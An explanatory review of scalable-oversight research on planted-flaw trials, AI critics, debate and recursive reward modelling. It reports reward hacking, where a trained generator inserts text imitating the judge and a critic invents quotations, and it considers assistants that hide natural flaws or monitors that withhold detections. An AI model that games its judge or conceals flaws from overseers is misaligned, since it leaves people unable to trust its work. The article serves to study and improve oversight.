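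The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that the help caused the changes. The assistant also lacked web search on two of the tests, while the baseline version of the AI had it. This probably contributed to a 26-point fall in people's accuracy on one test of factual questions.

The results on agents' plans come closest to the measures in a planted-flaw trial, because each plan was either safe or unsafe. Unassisted judges recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That share fell to 81.2% with the top three answers and 84.9% with subtasks, but fewer safe plans were wrongly flagged as unsafe.

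## When the error is planted in the AI's help

Jain and colleagues could measure how wrong verdicts mislead fact-checkers because their AI made mistakes on its own. Researchers can also plant mistakes by writing deliberately wrong help, then give it to randomly chosen judges and count how many follow it.

A trial that uses only a critic's ordinary output can hide what happens when the critic fails. Suppose unassisted judges find 30% of planted flaws. With a critique that names the flaw they find 60%, but with one that overlooks it they find only 10%, because they take the critique as a sign that the rest of the answer is sound. If the critic names a share *r* of the flaws, then

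detection rate with help = *r* × 60% + (1 − *r*) × 10%

When *r* is 90%, judges' detection rate is 55%, and the trial reports a gain of 25 points. This average doesn't show that judges do 20 points worse with help on the flaws that the critic overlooks. If *r* fell below 40%, judges would do better without help. This could happen if the answers came from a model that had learned which errors the critic overlooks, as OpenAI's sneaky prover did with its verifier.

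A critic's natural mistakes tend to fall on hard answers, so judges who do badly on those answers may have followed bad advice or found the answers difficult. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing both right and wrong help for the same answer and assigning it at random. Difficulty is then equal on average, and the help explains the difference in judges' accuracy.

### Four combinations of answer and help

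The full design crosses sound and flawed answers with right and wrong help. In the driving-times example, the original answer gives an average speed of 48 km/h and the altered one gives 50:

| | Right help | Wrong help |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer (50 km/h) | "The car spends longer at 40, so the average is below 50." Do judges find more flaws? | "50 is correct, since it is halfway between 60 and 40." Do judges miss flaws they would have found alone? |
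| Sound answer (48 km/h) | "This is correct: 240 km in 5 hours." Do judges raise fewer false alarms? | "This should be 50, halfway between 60 and 40." Do judges reject good work? |

Research on automation distinguishes two kinds of error that wrong help can cause. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes errors of omission, when people miss problems that an aid did not flag, and errors of commission, when they follow incorrect advice. The nonexistent bugs that CriticGPT reported could cause errors of commission.

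The AI can also criticize a correct part of a flawed answer, which is another reason to ask judges to name the flaw.

The design also needs unassisted judges for both kinds of answer, which makes six conditions. Without them, researchers can see that right help works better than wrong help, but they can't tell whether wrong help is worse than no help.

Wrong help should also resemble the critic's real mistakes. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes one way to produce it. The researchers had language models rewrite good human critiques of video captions to be less accurate, less complete or less constructive, changing one quality at a time. They used these critiques to test models, but the same method could show which kind of bad critique most harms human judgment.

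Psychologists have already run a similar design with medical images. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, edited images of tumours into normal mammograms and asked 152 people without medical training to look for them. Each person saw 300 mammograms with simulated advice from a computer:

| | Computer reports a cancer | Computer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour planted | 20 | 10 |
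| No tumour | 90 | 180 |

The computer classified about two thirds of the images correctly, within the range estimated for systems in clinics. But because tumours were rare, only 20 of its 110 alerts were correct. People still relied on it too much. They missed fewer tumours when the computer gave only definite alerts ("Cancer Present") than when it also showed a message on images it classified as clear. This suggests comparing an AI critic that outputs nothing when it finds no error with one that labels the answer sound.

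Making the AI's help wrong more often gives more data, but participants might notice and stop trusting it. Patterson and Kunar's participants each saw only ten tumours that the computer had missed, so one person's miss rate on them is a rough estimate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. Its advice made people less willing to admit that they did not know, but the study could not show whether advice that is usually right would do the same.

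### Over-reliance as a measured outcome

Studies measure over-reliance in several ways that are not all equivalent. *Tailored to you* (2026) counts how many of ten impossible AI suggestions a participant accepts in a list of proposed uses. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) defines over-reliance as the share of faulty AI drafts in which people fail to detect the error, and under-reliance as the rejection of error-free drafts. In a planted-flaw trial, these last two measures are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Neither rate isolates the effect of trust, because a person might have missed the same error in a stranger's text.

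*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer by recording what people thought before they saw the advice. In 560 assessments, medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. The AI's advice moved them across an important threshold 67 times, 29 from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The paper puts over-reliance at 7% (38 of 560). This probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was, since the 560 include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong.

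*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. None of these figures are for radiologists working alone, so each gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

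For a planted-flaw trial, the most informative measure is the change from working alone:

over-reliance on flawed answers = unassisted detection rate − detection rate with wrong help

over-reliance on sound answers = false-alarm rate with wrong help − unassisted false-alarm rate

In the invented example above, the first is 30% − 10%, or 20 points.

### Altered ratings of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings. The system, also called EduPanel, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. Participants were warned in the instructions to check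 the AI rather than copy it, but were not told that the researchers had altered some of its scores.

The researchers altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores, each by at least two points. They later discarded eight of these because the experts' opinions were unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26, nine were too favourable and 17 were too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of a reference score.

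The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting agreement of 1 or 2 as a catch, and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the excessive praise and 40% of the excessive criticism. They also found larger errors easier to catch:

| Difference from the AI's real score | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.77. This measure summarises performance across every possible threshold for a catch. It is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error receives less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Under the standard model, the AUC equals the expected share of correct choices when people see a planted error and a correct score side by side and pick the error. An AUC of 0.77 therefore corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0,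 similar to the d′ of 1.1 calculated from the rates of 44% and 10%.

These figures measure how well experts tell right help from wrong help, not how well the help lets them find flaws in a video. Experts may also have caught many of the errors without rechecking the video. An expert who had already scored a video 5 and then saw the AI score it 1 would disagree without looking again, which may be why larger errors were easier to catch. The paper describes changing the AI's scores but doesn't mention changing the written reasons beside them. If the reasons stayed the same, they may have contradicted the new scores, making the errors easier to spot.

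Experts who judge the AI by their own first opinion will also accept errors they share with it. One biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and only the AI noticed the mistake. If the researchers had changed the AI's score to rate the video as accurate, the experts would probably have agreed.

On the 86 scores that the researchers left unaltered, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's ratings. But one researcher had set the reference after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings. Nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. For the same reason, the study cannot measure how much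 harm the altered scores did.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

The experts often disagreed with the planted errors, but they changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing one, compared with 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating.

However, leaving a rating unchanged can be the right response. The experts rated each video before they saw the AI's rating, so an expert who had given a 4 and then rejected the AI's planted 1 had no reason to revise the 4. Of the revisions that followed planted errors, 17% moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. Calculated from the paper's percentages, that is about 11 of 312 ratings, so the planted errors seldom misled anyone.

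The revisions are also harder to interpret because, according to the paper, all those made after correct scores concerned 19% of those scores, or about 15 of the 80. Twelve experts would have given 180 ratings for those 15 scores, and about 163 of the ratings changed. Nearly every expert would have had to revise their ratings for the same few scores and leave the rest alone, which is surprising if they worked independently.

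Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, usefully separate scepticism (suspecting that a response may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. In one of the 18, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

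Other tasks provide clearer cases of noticing a problem without acting on it. When Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed code at high effort for Shen and colleagues, it accepted 28 wrong programs and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* similarly reports that people in one experiment were more likely to find a tumour and then dismiss it as harmless when the computer had marked the wrong place. This did not happen in all of the laboratory's experiments.

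If a trial records only the final verdict, these cases look like failures to see the flaw. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking judges for their doubts before their verdict. The timing of the help also matters. In the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer tumours than people who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. This is some evidence for having code reviewers read a program before its critique.

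### Wrong advice about illegal posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help with such reports on 450 people in Germany, split into three groups of 150. Everyone saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the section of German law that each illegal post broke. The illegal posts displayed banned symbols, called for crimes, incited hatred or offered drugs for sale.

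One group received a conventional recommendation, with one section highlighted and a short reason for it. Another saw arguments for and against several sections, with none selected in advance. The third had no AI help. In the two assisted groups, each person got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other, in varying order. The wrong advice favoured one of three kinds of section, illustrated here by a post that incited hatred:

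- a near miss, such as public incitement to crime
- an overbroad choice, such as defamation of religions
- an irrelevant choice, such as forgery of data

When help presented arguments for several sections, its wrong version gave the strongest support to the same incorrect section that the conventional version recommended. The share of people who chose the correct section was as follows:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
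|---|---|---|
| One recommended section | 46.0% | 86.7% |
| Arguments for and against several | 74.0% | 82.0% |

The 28-point advantage under AI error has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 39 points. Near misses misled people most, and the arguments helped most against them. The estimates in the paper's statistical model imply little or no advantage for irrelevant sections, although the paper describes an advantage for all three kinds of error.

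When the AI was right, people who saw arguments for several sections did 4.7 points worse and took longer (a median of 236 seconds against 204). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the two kinds of help were equally good. If *w* is the share of wrong advice and both differences are real, the advantage of showing several options is

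28 × *w* − 4.7 × (1 − *w*)

This is positive only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the conventional recommendation would be about 3 points ahead.

The comparison may also make the arguments look more effective than they are, because their wrong version still included the correct section, though with weaker support, while the conventional version gave reasons only for the wrong one. Memory could have raised accuracy in both groups, since the two illegal posts were variants of the same case and correct advice on the first revealed the answer to the second.

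Sekwenz and colleagues included an unassisted group but did not report how often it chose the correct section, which is the study's main gap as a test of assisted detection. If unassisted people were right 70% of the time, wrong recommendations did great harm and the arguments prevented it, but if they were right 40% of the time, even the wrong recommendations did no harm. The researchers compared all three groups only on the quality of their written explanations and found no reliable differences.

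The study cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate either, because the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts. Participants classified posts instead of looking for a flaw in an answer, so the advantage of seeing several options may not carry over to reading critiques.

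## What a gain in detection shows about overseeing stronger systems

Researchers run planted-flaw trials to learn whether AI help could let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A trial supports that conclusion only through a chain of four claims:

1. AI help raises the share of planted flaws that people find.
2. It also raises the share of natural flaws that they find.
3. It still does so when the system that wrote the answer is more capable than the judge.
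4. A system trained on the assisted judgments turns out better than one trained on unassisted judgments.

The experiments on summaries and code support the first claim. Each of the others can be false even if the one before it is true, so each needs its own evidence.

### Spotting the edit instead of the error

When Leike presented the design in 2023, someone in the audience objected that an edit may change the statistics of a text as well as its meaning. Judges or assistants could then learn to recognise edited answers, whether or not the edit did any harm. This skill would help them in the trial but not with natural flaws, which nobody planted. Leike agreed that such clues could be difficult to remove, and considered it an open question how much they would matter in practice. He gave the example of a judge who asks the assistant whether an answer looks as if somebody had told an AI system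 to insert a flaw.

Researchers can measure this effect by adding a third version of each answer, with a harmless edit. In the driving-times example, the person who changed 48 km/h to 50 would also write a version that changes only the wording, such as "On average you drive at 48 km/h". Each judge sees one of the three versions. If judges or their assistants react to editing itself, they will flag the harmlessly edited answers more often than the originals.

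Suppose assisted judges flag 50% of altered answers and 10% of originals, which gives a d′ of 1.28. If they also flag 10% of the harmlessly edited answers, they are responding to the errors. If they flag 40% of them, the d′ between altered and harmlessly edited answers is only 0.25, and most of their apparent skill came from noticing edits. Unassisted judges need the same control, because an assistant may be much better than a person at recognising edited text. If *A* is the share of altered answers that judges flag and *H* is the share of harmlessly edited ones, then

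gain from help = (*A* − *H* with help) − (*A* − *H* without help)

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. A language model broke the logic of each paper, for example by changing a claim that a method beat certain earlier methods into a claim that it beat all existing models. For comparison, it also made harmless edits, which left the logic intact, by switching sentences between active and passive voice, changing American spelling to British, adding small language mistakes, or moving tables and captions to the end. The broken logic had no significant effect on the AI systems' reviews, so there was no apparent detection that traces of editing could explain.

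These edits would be a weak control in a trial where judges did find the flaws, because moving a table leaves different signs of editing than rewriting a claim does. A better control would be a harmless edit by the same writer that changes about as many words in the same part of the answer. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. The climate raters in an earlier experiment had spelling on their list of problems, so a spelling mistake would have counted as a flaw for them.

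Harmless edits are also hard to make. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of AI systems that predict whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, began with rewrites of whole papers that were supposed to keep the meaning. None of the 28 passed the researchers' checks. Some changed how cautiously the paper stated a claim, and others presented a planned achievement as a completed one. Edits to single paragraphs worked better. One of the researchers inspected 20 that had passed the automated checks and judged all of them valid, but with so small a sample, the true share of invalid edits could still be as high as 14%.

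A harmless-edit control would not catch an assistant that uses signs of editing to decide where to look. Such an assistant would closely examine any sentence that looked edited, and would find a real error in the altered answer but nothing wrong in the harmlessly edited one. Its false-alarm rate would stay low, even though it had found the planted error more easily than it would have found a natural one. Asking judges to name the flaw would not reveal this either. Researchers could make the clue useless by scattering several harmless edits through every version, so that an edited sentence is no more likely than the others to contain the flaw.

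OpenAI's team used two other safeguards in its work on code. Contractors tried to get each inserted bug past an AI critic, which discouraged bugs with obvious clues, and the researchers trained classifiers to detect altered code. The small classifiers performed poorly, which is good evidence that the edits left no crude traces. But neither safeguard measures how much any remaining traces contribute to the benefit of AI assistance. A harmless-edit control can measure this at least partly.

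### Errors with no single location

Planted flaws may differ from natural ones even when the edit leaves no trace. Researchers record where they plant each flaw, which favours errors that sit in one place. In its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that its work had covered only errors that a critic could point out in one place. For example, two parts of a program may each work correctly but assume different time zones. No single line is wrong, so a reviewer who checks one function at a time will miss the error.

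Length adds to the problem. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code, and their critic could not open other files or search a larger project. They did not study bugs that extend over many lines and are difficult to explain. A critique that quotes a passage and comments on it is better suited to the errors in their trial than to bugs of that kind.

Where an answer key exists, researchers can test whether the benefit carries over from planted flaws to natural ones by giving judges the same help with each, in the same kind of task, and comparing the gains. In OpenAI's results on code, CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on detected bugs than on inserted ones, which suggests that the benefit may shrink.

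McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which should produce errors closer to those models usually make. OpenAI's sneaky prover shows that a model can learn to write flaws that are hard to catch. But a model trying to make mistakes may make different ones from a model trying to get the answer right, so model-written flaws need the same comparison with natural ones.

### When the system knows more than the judge

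Help that works on natural flaws today might stop working as systems become more capable. In a planted-flaw trial, somebody on the research side has to understand each flaw well enough to write it or confirm that it does harm, so people plant only flaws they can think of. A system that knows more than they do could make other kinds of mistakes or hide flaws that no contractor would have thought to insert. Using a model to write the flaws widens the range, but people still have to confirm that each edit makes the answer worse.

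A person may be able to confirm an error without being able to find it or solve the problem. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies on this idea to compare models on advanced mathematics. Even when people cannot check a long, technical solution in full, they can often check a specific objection to it, such as a counterexample, a missing assumption or an invalid step. For example, a counterexample to a claim about whole numbers can sometimes be confirmed by multiplication alone, however difficult the supposed proof is.

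This reply works best in mathematics and code, where an objection can come with a proof. Even there, OpenAI warned that some answers may be so complex that an expert with a model's help could not evaluate them correctly. The absence of an objection is also much less informative than a confirmed one, because the judge cannot tell whether the answer is sound or the critic missed the flaw.

Most of these trials also assume that the assistant is trying to help. If it is, its mistakes are failures of ability, and researchers can estimate how often they occur. A capable assistant with other aims might report some flaws and keep quiet about others. Traces of editing could then matter for safety as well as for measurement, because an assistant that recognised planted flaws from them could report all of those and do well in the trial while hiding natural flaws.

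In July 2024, Leike argued that developers could largely solve this problem by learning to draw out everything a model can do, which researchers call eliciting its capabilities. He called this a bold claim and invited his audience to disagree. He gave three arguments:

- Developers use models to score answers during training and to monitor other models. If they can get those models to use their full ability, unsafe behaviour will more often fail. If it is also easier to detect such behaviour than to produce it, an agent could not get much past a monitor of similar size.
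- A model that puts all its ability into the task has none left for plotting. Leike conceded that a model could do nothing on most tasks and turn against its developer only in rare cases, but he thought that even this would take some capacity on every task.
- Developers could deliberately train a model to deceive them or insert subtle security holes, see whether they catch it, and improve their defences if they don't.

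The third argument is the most useful for planted-flaw trials because it describes an experiment researchers can run. The first works only if researchers can tell that a monitor is using its full ability. A monitor that withholds what it has detected may be hard to distinguish from one that has detected nothing, especially on tasks where people have no answer key.

Experiments with models in place of people suggest that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who tested four games in which one model oversees another. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in skill, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. A trial with a system at one level of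 ability therefore cannot show how much benefit would remain with a stronger system.

### Assistants that check assistants

Leike proposed to deal with the growing gap in stages, under the name recursive reward modelling. The idea is to use AI assistants to help people evaluate an AI system, and to train those assistants with help from simpler assistants. He described the tasks as a hierarchy:

- Level one consists of tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves. Developers can train a model on them with ordinary RLHF.
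- At level two, people need help, but the level-one assistant is enough.
- At level three, people need the level-two assistant. They could not check that assistant's work directly, but they can check it with the help of the level-one assistant.

Reviewing a large code base, for instance, could be a level-two task if people can confirm the bugs that an assistant points out. Confirming a bug is sometimes difficult, because the assistant may have to write a complicated test to prove that the bug exists, and the test may also contain bugs. The person would then use a second assistant to check the test. Leike added that developers would have to divide the work so that the checks do not depend on one another in a circle.

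He mainly hoped to use the hierarchy to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Level two would include all research whose flaws people could confirm once someone had pointed them out. He thought level two alone would get developers very far. He raised the objection that a system might learn to write proposals that look good to people but have a fundamental flaw. He replied that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, people are in trouble anyway. Anyone with a good idea would struggle to convince others, who would find it as hard to evaluate the idea as to come up with it themselves. His reply is a reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but it isn't evidence that the hierarchy would catch a deliberately hidden flaw.

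The hierarchy works only if developers know which level a task belongs to. Leike said developers would very quickly reach the point where it is hard to know when to trust an assistant, because they can't directly evaluate some of its tasks. A model might understand the levels better than its developers do. If a level-four task appeared in training designed for level three, the model could recognise it and do whatever it wanted, since nobody could check the result. Leike didn't know how developers would determine a task's level, and he called knowing when to trust an assistant a core open part of the idea.

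Planted errors could test individual links in the hierarchy. Researchers could plant errors in the level-two assistant's critiques and measure how many a person notices with help from the level-one assistant. This would extend the trials in which researchers deliberately make the AI's help wrong. A good result would justify trusting the assistant on new tasks only if those tasks were at the same level as the ones in the trial, and developers do not know how to establish that.

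OpenAI's research on critics covered only what McAleese and colleagues describe as the first step of recursive reward modelling. They say they do not know when developers should add another step or whether critics will work well for that purpose.

### Better labels from weaker judges

The last claim in the chain concerns training. In RLHF, the judges' verdicts are the labels that determine which answers a developer rewards. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves the labels when the judge is weaker than the system that wrote the answer. All their judges were language models, so the study provides no direct evidence about people.

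The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The researchers planted no errors, and a program determined which answers were correct. In the debate condition, a critic based on the same stronger model decided whether it agreed with the answer and explained why. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

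Their main measure was macro-F1. Each verdict, correct or incorrect, gets an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × right verdicts of that kind / (all verdicts of that kind + all answers of that kind)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A perfect judge gets 1. The results, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
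|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers only cases where the judge's verdict was right, including all such cases for logic and a sample of them for code. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

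Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Since neither condition held in those pairs, the study cannot show which mattered more. The researchers also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

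A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, objected that macro-F1 can make one random judge look better than another. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% of answers at random scores about 0.40. A critic could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making an overly trusting judge more suspicious. The error rates largely rule out this explanation. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same. This resembles group A in the earlier example, whose sensitivity improved, rather than group B.

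In the same discussion, a reader complained that the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the method was more like an elaborate grader than a contest between opponents. The researchers accepted that their form of debate was not adversarial. The study therefore provides evidence about critics that try to be right, and most of the trials with people also assume that critics do this.

A single critique was enough in the three pairs that benefited, since further rounds of argument changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts. The judges in these pairs also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they added almost nothing to what the critic achieved alone. A developer might still want a weaker judge because it is easier to trust, but a judge that only reproduces the critic's verdicts would offer little protection against a critic that misleads it.

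Despite the paper's title, Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels. They acknowledge that better labels do not guarantee a better or more robust model.

### Training changes the answers

A planted-flaw trial measures judges on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers, so better labels may not produce a better system. If the judge makes a consistent mistake, the model can learn to produce answers that trigger it, which researchers call reward hacking. The judge's accuracy at the start of training may then be a poor guide to its accuracy later.

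Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model with and without a critic. Their judge was also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was weaker than the model being trained and did not change. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

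The same model learned to write solutions as the generator and to argue against them as the critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, before any penalties for format or length.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the generator's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The generator learned to add comments to its solutions that were written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

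With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model kept most of its improvement. The best accuracy on problems outside the training set was as follows:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, although the gain was only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. On tasks without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so when to stop training.

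This is the most direct support for the last claim in the chain, but it depended on careful adjustment. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost all problems by writing long objections that impressed the judge. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They think a critic trained this way will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply a second time made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable.

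The training also shows that a critic's instructions may not determine how it behaves. In some runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It still learned to argue against almost everything, because it was rewarded only for rejections. In other runs, with the weakened judge, they told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts were worse, but the generator learned to ignore its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as in runs without them. This is somewhat reassuring about unhelpful assistants, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test because they only prompted the model to mislead and did not train it to.

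A good critic might therefore help judges in a trial without helping in training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from critics that did not learn alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, also from 2026, suggests otherwise. The study imitated some effects of training by having a model write several answers and keeping the one the judge liked best. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic along with the generator added little. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so it remains unclear whether a critic has to keep learning.

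Training a critic to be persuasive when it is right also proved hard. When Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward the critic, it soon learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. OpenAI found a similar gap in 2022 between recognising a flawed summary and explaining the flaw.

False alarms can also cancel the benefit of better detection. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected the most errors but produced no significant gain in accuracy, partly because it rejected 35% of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but improved accuracy. It needed 2.3 rejections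 for each useful correction, while self-review needed 6.6.

The false rejections did little damage in that experiment because the first model repeated its answer after 15 of the 18. If it had changed its answer all 18 times, its accuracy would have fallen below what it achieved without a reviewer. A model can't disregard a bad label in training, so the false-alarm rates missing from OpenAI's experiments with people matter for training as well as for measuring detection.

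All these training results come from tasks with definite answers. Developers most need help with tasks that have none, such as judging research proposals, and there is little evidence about those. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) covers 44 economics meta-analyses, whose authors ranked AI reports on their own papers. Havranek and Irsova had expected two tools in which several models debate to beat a single report by one model, but they concluded that debate probably did not make the feedback more useful. This kind of debate has no judge who must accept or reject an answer, so the result is only loosely relevant to oversight.

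### Use by AI companies

Evidence from real use could test the whole chain at once, but little of it is public. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into the process people use to label training data. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

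These statements are compatible. OpenAI said only that it was starting this work, and its researchers later described CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment. OpenAI does use its later code reviewer in everyday work, but whether this counts as an exception depends on how scalable oversight is defined. Bodkin and colleagues cite a definition about supervising AI training, and the published figures don't show whether the code reviewer improved any model's training. Companies may also use critics without describing them publicly. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that few long-term studies had followed oversight methods in production and measured the quality of the resulting models.

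The volume of AI-written work may be a more immediate problem than its difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI systems write at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and argue that this will overwhelm human reviewers long before the code is too advanced for experts to understand. They describe a development process at Anthropic that relies on automatic reviews, with people stepping in only for exceptions. A trial that gives a person 50 minutes to review a short program shows what assisted judges can do, but not what they will catch if they read only a small part of the output.

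Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, which could help measure this. A company would direct an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the oversight it uses in production catches the attempt. This is close to a planted-flaw trial under working conditions. The proposal concentrates on automated oversight, but a company could also use the planted sabotage to measure how often people notice it with and without AI help.
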